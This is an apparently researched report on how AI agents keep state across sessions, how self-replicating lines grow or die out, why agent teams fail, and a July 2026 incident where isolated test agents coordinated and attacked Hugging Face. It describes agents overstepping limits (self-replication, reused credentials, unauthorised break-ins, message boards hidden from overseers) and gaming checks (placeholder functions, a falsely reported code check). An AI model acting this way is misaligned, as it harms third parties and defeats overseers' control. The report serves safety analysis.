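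An agent built on a stateless model can therefore still keep state between sessions. With a folder of notes, it can work on the same project for months.

### How results pass from one session to another

Memory features are the most familiar form of carry-over. ChatGPT began saving facts that users asked it to remember in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that gathers information from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it released a more capable version. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Digital Trends' *Your AI Saves Your Details. It Still Doesn’t Remember You* explains that these features supply stored details alongside the user's next question but don't change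 the model itself.

Such memories can last a long time. OpenAI says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it, and OKDiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA* reports that Gemini keeps remembered information for up to 18 months. Mistakes can last too. Clubic's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* reports that ChatGPT was still treating a journalist's fictional stock-market exercise as real six months later. It also reports that researchers planted a false memory in an agent, OpenClaw, with a single email. OpenClaw's makers objected that the test ignored their advice on handling untrusted messages. But these memories generally belong to one user's account, so they connect that person's sessions, not strangers' sessions.

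Files and code repositories can connect many more sessions. The clearest example is Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code people write into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000, an average of about 50 lines and $10 per session. The finished compiler could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. The agents coordinated their changes through a shared repository, according to InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). Work in a repository lasts until somebody removes it, and even then the repository usually keeps older versions.

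The compiler shows that a sequential project can succeed through thousands of small contributions. But Carlini gave all the agents the same goal and a place to store their work. A misaligned agent would have to find its own storage and hide it from the people in charge.

Stored notes can also make an agent worse. When Khanal and colleagues added a simple memory system to their ten models, it lowered or failed to improve every model's score on long tasks. Mittal found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when agents worked from a shortened history and a summary of their progress than when they could see the full history. A repository of working code may be more useful than notes because a later session can run the code to check it.

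Credentials and accounts let later sessions reuse access that an earlier one gained, and access can be harder to regain than information. In AISI's July 2026 test, some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, although nobody had planned for them to share anything. A stolen password works until its owner changes it, and an account works until somebody closes it, which could take years if nobody notices the theft. Companies can shorten this period by issuing credentials that expire after a few hours, so later sessions have to obtain access again.

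Agents can also leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents did on a shared message board in July 2026. A message is lost if the place where it was left is deleted, unless another instance has copied it elsewhere. Hidden coordination would be harder to interrupt, because overseers cannot delete messages they don't recognise.

Text from one session may enter the training data of a later model. OpenAI says that it may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left the relevant setting on, though by default it doesn't use content from business and education customers. This is potentially the most durable channel because training changes the weights, which every copy of the new model shares. But it is slow, and it is hard to control because an agent cannot choose which chats developers use and one conversation is a tiny part of the data. A password would probably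 have expired by the time the new model came out, so this channel is better for passing on a general habit or idea than for continuing a break-in.

People carry results between sessions too. A criminal can copy a useful answer from one chat into another, and an ordinary user can unknowingly copy an answer that contains a harmful instruction. Some products make this easy. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google introduced in March 2026 for moving memories into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the user copies a request into another company's assistant, then pastes the resulting summary into Gemini. Information can thus pass between models that have no technical connection. It can last as long as the user wants to keep it, though she may notice something odd and delete it.

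### Why unconnected sessions rarely complete a plan

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that ordinary deployment would produce a sequential harm by accident. Millions of sessions serve different users with largely unrelated aims. One instance edits a school newsletter while another repairs a shop's website. Neither can see what the other did or use the other's files or passwords.

Suppose 1,000 sessions each complete one random stage of a five-stage break-in, each at a company picked at random from 10,000. The chance that at least one company suffers all five stages is about 1 in 33,000. The stages must also happen in the right order, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 4 million. If one person directed the same 1,000 successes at a single company, each stage would succeed about 200 times.

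This is a strong argument against treating the total number of successes across a deployment as progress towards a disaster. It does not apply to a criminal who collects the results himself, and it is weaker for threshold harms, where the successes can come in any order. It also assumes that the sessions are unrelated, although copies of one model have the same weights.

### Acting alike without contact

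Copies of one model could coordinate without communicating. If they have the same dispositions and see similar situations, they may make the same choice, much as two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main entrance because each expects the other to think of it.

Suppose a model tends to leave a backdoor in any payment system it works on. A thousand instances at a thousand companies could then create a thousand backdoors without communicating with each other. If the instances also tended to react to the same public event, such as an announcement that the model will be withdrawn, they could use those backdoors at about the same time, which could cause a threshold harm. A sequential plan is harder because each instance also needs information about which stages are complete.

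There is some evidence that copies act alike. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which all the runs succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. But these figures only describe the runs' results, and agents that make different choices may still get the same result because a task is very easy or impossible for the model.

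Copies can also differ in whether they break the rules. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 broke them in nine of its 43 runs. If each copy independently broke the rules at that rate, a plan that needed five particular copies to do so would work about once in 2,500 tries, but a harm that needed any five out of 100 copies to do so would be almost certain.

Similar behaviour also doesn't imply a shared aim. If every instance tries to please its own user, instances at rival companies behave alike while working against each other. A plan spanning many sessions would require instances to care about something beyond their own sessions, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue. AISI's agents seem to have acted to complete their current task, and such an agent may have no reason to help a later one.

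Lasting work environments strengthen the reply to the sceptics more than similarity alone does. When agents return to the same repository or server, a later instance can see what an earlier one did, even if the earlier one left no message. It might find a program with too many permissions, or a half-finished tool, and use it for its own task. The sessions' targets are then no longer random, and a later instance can tell from the environment which stage comes next.

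More work seems to be happening under these conditions. Besides the compiler project, Anthropic reports that the number of changes merged into its own code each day grew more than tenfold, and that it had to replace the system that stores them. That total includes changes by people, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. It suggests how quickly the contents of a shared environment can outgrow what people can check. A repository usually records who made each change, which helps defenders trace a harmful one if they know to look for it.

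## When one success pays for further attempts

A later session can build on a stolen password or a half-finished tool, but someone has to pay for that session. Some successes provide the money or computers for further attempts. An agent that steals money can rent more computers, and one that copies itself onto someone else's machine adds an instance that can make its own attempts. The number of attempts then depends on how many earlier ones succeeded.

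### The reproduction number

The mathematics of this kind of growth goes back to Francis Galton's nineteenth-century study of why family names die out. In a branching process, every instance starts a random number of new ones, independently and with the same odds. The reproduction number, m, is the average number of new working instances that one instance starts before it is stopped. One instance therefore leads on average to m² instances in the second generation and m^n in the nth.

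If m is below 1, the line is certain to die out. The same is true when m is exactly 1, unless every instance starts exactly one other. If m is above 1, the line may survive, and if it does, it eventually grows in proportion to m^n. *Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment* (2009) restates this classical result.

Even a line with a high m can easily die out early. Suppose each instance has a 10% chance of starting 20 new ones and otherwise starts none, so that m is 2. Let q be the chance that the line from a single instance dies out. It ends at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise it has 20 branches, which must all die out, so

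q = 0.9 + 0.1 × q^20

The solution below 1 is about 0.918, so a single start dies out about 92% of the time, even though the average number of instances doubles every generation. But the chance that 50 independent starts all die out is 0.918^50, or about 1.4%. Most lines that fail do so at the first step. Once the first instance has started its 20 new instances, the line has an 82% chance of surviving.

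A line can still do harm before it dies out. When m is below 1, each start leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) instances in total, including the first. That is two instances if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. With m at 0.9, a criminal who pays for 50 starts would get about 500 instances.

The same model works for money. If an attempt costs c and has probability p of bringing in G, the average attempt pays for pG/c more. This is m, and it is above 1 exactly when attempts are profitable on average. In Xiao and colleagues' search of smart contracts, attempts costing $3,476 would have brought in $3,694, so m was about 1.06. Suppose a thief started with $3,476, spent all his takings on further attempts at the same odds, and never ran out of contracts. He would still have about a 79% chance of going broke, because only about one attempt in 1,400 succeeds.

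### Shared conditions and active defence

The 1.4% figure depends on the 50 starts being independent. If they share a weakness, so that they all succeed or all fail at the first step, the chance that every line dies out rises to about 90%.

Conditions can also change for every instance at once, as when a software update closes a route they all use. Schinazi (2016), in *Survival in locally and globally changing environments*, describes a result that Smith and Wilkinson proved in 1969 for populations whose conditions are the same for all members of a generation but vary at random between generations. Such a population can survive only if the average natural logarithm of m is above 0, which is a stricter requirement than an average m above 1. Suppose m is 4 in half of the generations and 0.2 in the other half. The average m is 2.1, but a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the population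 by 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, so the population eventually dies out.

Variety has the opposite effect if new members usually inherit their parent's conditions. Schinazi proves that such a population can survive even when the average m across all conditions is below 1, if some conditions give an m above 1 and changes are rare enough. The lines in good conditions keep growing while the others disappear. Identical copies that depend on one flaw are closer to the shared case. Copies that use different tools or kinds of machine, and pass on whatever works, would be harder to eliminate.

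Defenders can lower m directly. If they stop a share f of all instances before these can start any others, m falls to (1 − f) × m. The table applies this to the example above, including the original 50 instances.

| Share of instances stopped early | m | One start dies out | All 50 starts die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 92% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 95% | 10% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 98% | 37% |
| 50% or more | 1 or less | 100% | 100% |

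Defenders therefore need to stop only a fraction 1 − 1/m of the copies, which is half when m is 2 and 90% when m is 10.

### Tests of self-replication

An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of its model and supporting software on another computer without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the necessary skills separately, with tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

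The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks were simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several of them in sequence without being detected. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on the computers and keeping their access. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

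An agent's success rate on each stage can be much higher than its success rate on the whole sequence. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. An instance would then need eight tries at the full sequence to bring m above 1.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave each agent the address of a server with one deliberate weakness and no defences, and told it to break in and set up a working AI model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

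| Model | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 16 of 48 (33%) |

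The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but Opus 4.6 did not copy itself. Agents have no access to the weights of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so these models installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download. Those copies would therefore have had Qwen's success rate when making further copies. The percentages also leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its rate to 15%. A determined criminal could probably avoid many refusals, since Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently often prevented them in the Qwen models.

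The success rate fell with each generation. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first server, its copies in 9% on a second, and their copies in 6% on a third. Agents gained full control of 64% of the first servers and about 95% of the later ones, so the decline came from failures to set up the new copy. Because the servers had different weaknesses, it is hard to tell whether the copies themselves were worse. If each instance had only one attempt, three generations in a row would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. The researchers could study the later generations because they saved successful copies and ran them many times.

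The researchers also ran one continuous chain. From a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before they stopped it. This shows a chain is possible on undefended machines, but one run is little evidence of how often it would work.

Each attempt produced at most one copy, so m is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts an instance can make before somebody stops it. An agent with a 6% success rate needs 17 attempts to bring m above 1, one with 33% needs four, and one with 81% needs two.

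The number of attempts an instance would get is much less certain. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that made one attempt an hour for ten days, with a 6% success rate, would have an m of about 14. If defenders stopped it after the first attempt, m would be 0.06. The ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, but an agent that moves about 119 gigabytes of model weights may be much easier to notice.

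### Rogue replication

In 2024, METR described a danger it called rogue replication, in which AI systems get and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown. The systems must copy themselves, and the copies must also keep paying for or controlling their computers while companies and the police try to stop them.

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and considered whether rogue replication was close. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was about 13 hours. METR still thought rogue replication was very unlikely through April. Agents that solved hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and avoiding fraud investigators would require far more reliability than running a small business.

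This is the original argument from unreliability, and it is stronger here than against a single theft because a copy has to avoid a fatal mistake every day it runs. If it has a 5% chance each day of an error that exposes it, it lasts 20 days on average. If it starts one new copy every 25 days, m is 0.8 and the line dies out. Halving the daily risk would double its average life and raise m to 1.6. A fairly small gain in reliability can therefore turn a line that would die out into one that may grow.

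Air and colleagues published their results in May 2026, just after the period METR had projected. The results don't contradict METR's judgement, because nobody was defending the servers, but that judgement doesn't cover later models. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

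Specialists disagreed about what the experiment meant. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. In the same article, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test servers to "soft jelly" and says he expects even moderate monitoring would make the results much less alarming. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins argues that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are the more immediate danger, and that a model as large as Claude Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself.

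Watkins's distinction matters for m. A criminal can do damage even with an m below 1, because he can download a small open model, pay for the first instances and start again whenever a line of instances dies out. A misaligned model that a company keeps on its own servers would first have to copy its weights elsewhere and find hardware able to run them.

It would also have to try, and the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in simulations of real workplaces without telling them to replicate, and more than half of the models copied themselves under work pressure. Those agents already had access to a cluster of machines, so the result shows that they were ready to take more resources than they should, which falls short of escaping.

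### What limits growth

A copy on rented computers has to earn enough to pay its rent. Air and colleagues put the rent for hardware that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. At that rate, the $218 profit from Xiao and colleagues' search would keep one copy running for four and a half to nine days. RepliBench tests some of the skills needed to obtain money, but not whether an agent can keep earning more than it spends over many weeks. Live Science mentions a study by scientists linked to Alibaba in which an experimental agent mined cryptocurrency without permission, so an agent may at least look for income without being asked.

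Stolen computing is free, but few machines on the internet have the powerful graphics processors that these models need. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines with a weakness the agent can exploit is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test whether agents could find them, because they gave their agents the addresses. They expect the search to become easier as capable models get smaller and more companies install suitable hardware.

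Owners can also remove intruders, but the experiment did not measure how often they would, because the servers had neither monitoring nor staff. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a related test, in which an automated process reclaims resources by repeatedly shutting down the services an agent has set up. This tests how an agent reacts to losing copies, but such a process is a much weaker opponent than a security team looking for an intruder.

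Copies also compete with one another. Suppose 1,000 machines are suitable, and each instance would start two new ones if all the machines were free. Once copies occupy half of the machines, half of the attempts reach a machine that is already taken, so m falls to 1 and growth stops. A single copy reaches that point after nine doublings. Copies of one model may compete sooner, because they are likely to choose the same targets. Competition limits thefts too, since a smart contract can be emptied only once. The experiment couldn't measure this competition, because each attempt had its own target.

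Growth also makes discovery more likely. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing any given copy on a given day, they will take about 100 days on average to notice a single copy, but with 100 copies they have a 63% chance of noticing at least one on the first day. Finding one copy helps more if it leads defenders to the others. In Palisade's tests, agents set up their copies in many different ways, which would make it harder to search for all of them with one rule. If defenders find only some of the copies, they have to keep finding them faster than the rest can replace them.

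## How groups of agents fail to work together

Starting a thousand instances is much easier than getting them to work together on one project. A company of a thousand people has managers who divide the work, specialists whom everyone knows to ask, and staff who remember last month's decisions. A new instance starts without any of this and has no information about what the other 999 are doing unless it is provided. A thousand instances also form 499,500 pairs that could interfere with each other's work. These problems hardly matter when each instance attacks a different target, but in a long operation against one target they can make a group do worse than a single agent. Most of the evidence comes from agents doing legitimate work, especially programming.

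### Common failures

Agents often repeat work another agent has already done. When 16 agents wrote a C compiler for Anthropic, they tended to write new code for things the compiler could already do, so Carlini gave one of them the job of merging the duplicates.

Agents that share files can also destroy each other's work. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes agents translating a large program in a shared folder. About two minutes after they began, one ran a command that set aside everyone's unsaved changes. Another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards all unsaved work.

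Agents also fail to share information that other agents need. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes an agent in charge of phone services that had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervising agent. The supervising agent didn't request it, and the logins kept failing.

Agents sometimes accept another agent's mistake as fact. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that told its partner it would add a check at particular lines of a program, and later reported that it had done so. The partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the finished code.

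Agents may also agree too soon. If two of three agents make the same mistake, the third may drop its correct answer and adopt theirs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier research that documented this pressure to conform in debates between agents.

Finally, a group may produce something that none of its agents has properly checked. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, agents playing the staff of a software company wrote a chess program that passed their review because it compiled, but it had bugs and the agents had not tested it against the rules of chess. Such failures are easy to miss. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, about 75% of failures produced a plausible but useless answer and no error message.

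### How often each failure occurs

Cemri and colleagues collected records of 1,642 runs by seven systems in which several agents work together on programming, mathematics or general tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. Its labels were 94% accurate when checked against human experts.

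| Group of failures | Share of all failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Cooperation between agents | 32% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

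A lone agent could make many of these mistakes, such as repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning, so a group has most of its members' weaknesses as well as some new ones. The types that most clearly need a second agent are withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and not asking for clarification, which together make up less than 10% of the total.

Better organisation helped even when the model stayed the same. In the simulated software company, giving the chief executive agent the final say improved task success by 9.4%, and checking the work against the task's overall aim improved it by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't solve the problem. But they mostly used GPT-4o and other models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may overstate how often current agents make these mistakes.

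*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification, based on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It does not show how often the same lapses occur in groups that succeed.

### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers and others, directly tested whether teams of agents do better than single agents. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

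They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another, and a hybrid team combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent.

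| Tasks | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −39% | −70% |

Centralised teams raised the average score on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. One agent could read regulatory filings while others looked into other sources, and the coordinator could combine the findings. A single agent had to search the sources one at a time and didn't cover any of them in depth.

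In the game, an agent had to make objects from raw materials. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up steps they could have spent on the task.

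Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because decentralised teams still did slightly better on the office tasks, where single agents completed 63%. The formula the researchers fitted to their results explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing.

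The study estimated that independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from records of the runs, rather than the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. A coordinator that checks results does seem to limit errors.

These results also aren't evidence against making many attempts and keeping the best. The independent teams joined all their answers without choosing between them, so they had no way to pick out a rare success. The total budget was also fixed, as in McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of long and short runs, so each added agent left less for the others.

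### Two agents, one program

CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues, tests a kind of cooperation that programmers need every day. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. People had confirmed that the features were compatible, but adding both usually meant changing some of the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could message its partner. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features.

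Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use, so the two features didn't work together.

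The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to an agent acting as if its partner's work would not exist, despite having received a clear message about it. Broken commitments accounted for 32%, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26%. Pairs that began with a plan had clashing edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for pairs that didn't.

Larger groups did worse still. On 46 easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if each agent adds another feature that could fail. A simple model separates this from the effect of coordination. Let s be the chance that an agent's own part works and c the chance that any two parts are compatible. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if all these chances are independent, the whole program works with probability

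s^n × c^(n(n − 1)/2)

The results for two and three agents fit this formula if s is about 89% and c about 87%. It then predicts 28% for four agents, close to the actual 30%. For ten agents whose features all overlapped, it predicts about a 1 in 1,400 chance of success, compared with 30% if the parts never conflicted. Three results from a small experiment can't confirm the formula, but it shows how quickly a group's chance of success can fall as the number of possible conflicts grows, even when every agent is fairly good at its own part.

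CooperBench also makes cooperation harder than it has to be, because neither agent can see the other's code until the end. Most programming teams merge their work often and find conflicts early.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

According to Carlini, each of the agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler worked on its own copy of the code and regularly merged its changes with those of the others. The agents had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

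This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on making it compile a different small program. Then the agents moved on to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and progress stopped. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, which made running 16 agents no better than running one.

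Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents find and fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

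Suppose the compiler had 20 bugs, any of which would stop the kernel from working. If all sixteen agents hit the same bug first, they would fix one bug per round. If the new test instead led each agent to one of the 20 at random, they would find about 11 different bugs in the first round. The agents still needed another technique to find pairs of files that failed together but compiled correctly on their own.

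The agents wrote the code, but Carlini worked out how to divide the work, which was possible only because a working compiler already existed. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. He still could not get the agents to remove several of the compiler's limitations.

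### Eleven days to translate Bun

A later project had about four times as many agents working at once. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, wanted to translate its code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun had over 535,000 lines of Zig. In May 2026, he used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 Claude agents at a time, and finished in 11 days. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

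The work divided easily because agents could translate each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files by following the original. When the first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a workflow sorted them by file and shared them among the agents. Two other agents reviewed every change, with instructions to look for faults. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that had made it. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code that compiled without errors would free the same memory twice.

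Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, with over a million individual checks. The tests were written in a different language from the program, so they worked on both versions. Two days after the agents first ran the full set on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The agents eventually passed every test without deleting or skipping any, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

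He decided to keep the original structure, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried the process on three files first. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents and corrected the instructions that caused trouble. After agents began undoing one another's work, he banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. When he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He noticed this and changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

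The finished version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral judge of the project. But some outside evidence indicates that the project produced usable software. Willison searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new version of Bun was already in use.

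### Work that gains from numbers

These studies and projects support the general rule that adding agents helps when the work splits into parts that each agent can do and check separately, and may do harm when the parts depend closely on each other. For example, an agent can redo a translated file that fails its tests without affecting the rest. But when two features are built on conflicting assumptions, each may pass its own tests and the combined program may still fail.

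Work on the same project can be easy to share among agents at one stage and hard at another. The compiler was easy to share while the agents had hundreds of separate tests, hard when they reached the kernel, and easier again once Carlini found a way to divide the kernel. Both large projects also copied the behaviour of existing software, which gave the agents something to check their work against. According to Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the C compiler and thinks that rewriting and translating software are becoming natural jobs for AI, and that design matters more than before.

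Even work that divides well has a best team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building applications, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. Token use is weak evidence of how good the applications were.

Criminals can choose work that many agents can do without communicating, such as looking for flaws in different files or writing to different victims. An intrusion into one company's network is harder to divide, because one agent might change a password that another is using or set off an alarm that exposes them all. But an operator who finds that a team does worse than one agent can use just one. Poor teamwork therefore limits how much extra copies add, without making the best single agent less capable.

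All three controlled studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably do better in groups, but the evidence is indirect. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher, both in teams and alone. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive versions of Claude. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Sumner's agents used an early version of Claude Fable 5, which is more capable still. None of this shows whether the gap between a team and a single agent has narrowed, because a better model also does better alone.

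### Whether copies cooperate more easily

Copies of one model use words in the same way, organise code similarly and are likely to understand one another's notes, which might help them work together. An operator can also correct all of them at once. When Sumner changed an instruction, dozens of agents stopped writing placeholders.

But similar habits also lead copies to choose the same work. Carlini's agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, and copies of one model tend to find the same problem obvious. Two people who choose the same job can talk it over, or one may prefer something else. Copies need an arbitrary rule that gives them different work, such as the task files in the compiler project or the random selection of kernel files.

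Similar agents don't necessarily understand each other, either. The pairs in CooperBench ran the same model, yet their most common problem was that one agent didn't take account of what the other had said it was doing. Khatua and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's code has to take some claims on trust. If training is part of the cause, both copies would be too cautious in the same way. The researchers didn't report results for pairs of different models, so their work can't show whether such pairs would cooperate better.

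Checking raises a similar problem, because copies share many errors and a reviewer may miss the same things as the agent it reviews. Bun's reviewing agents caught real bugs, so a fresh copy that has different instructions and doesn't see the author's reasoning is useful. Most of the 19 faults that got through, though, came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an agent copied a line that both performed an action and checked its result. Rust leaves such lines out of the version that users receive, so the program stopped performing the action. The fault reached the finished program even though two reviewers running the same model checked every change.

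## The July 2026 case: 1,200 isolated agents and a shared message board

In the compiler and Bun projects, people gave the agents a common goal and a shared place to work. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found both on their own. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. It is also a test of whether large numbers of agents can make up for their unreliability on real systems when nobody is directing the work.

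### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. The test's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model.

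OpenAI switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse for the test because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could fetch software from the same internal server, where one agent could see traces of what the others were doing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a request for other agents on a shared server |
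| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from the agents makes the server fail |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh server, which wipes the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
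| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

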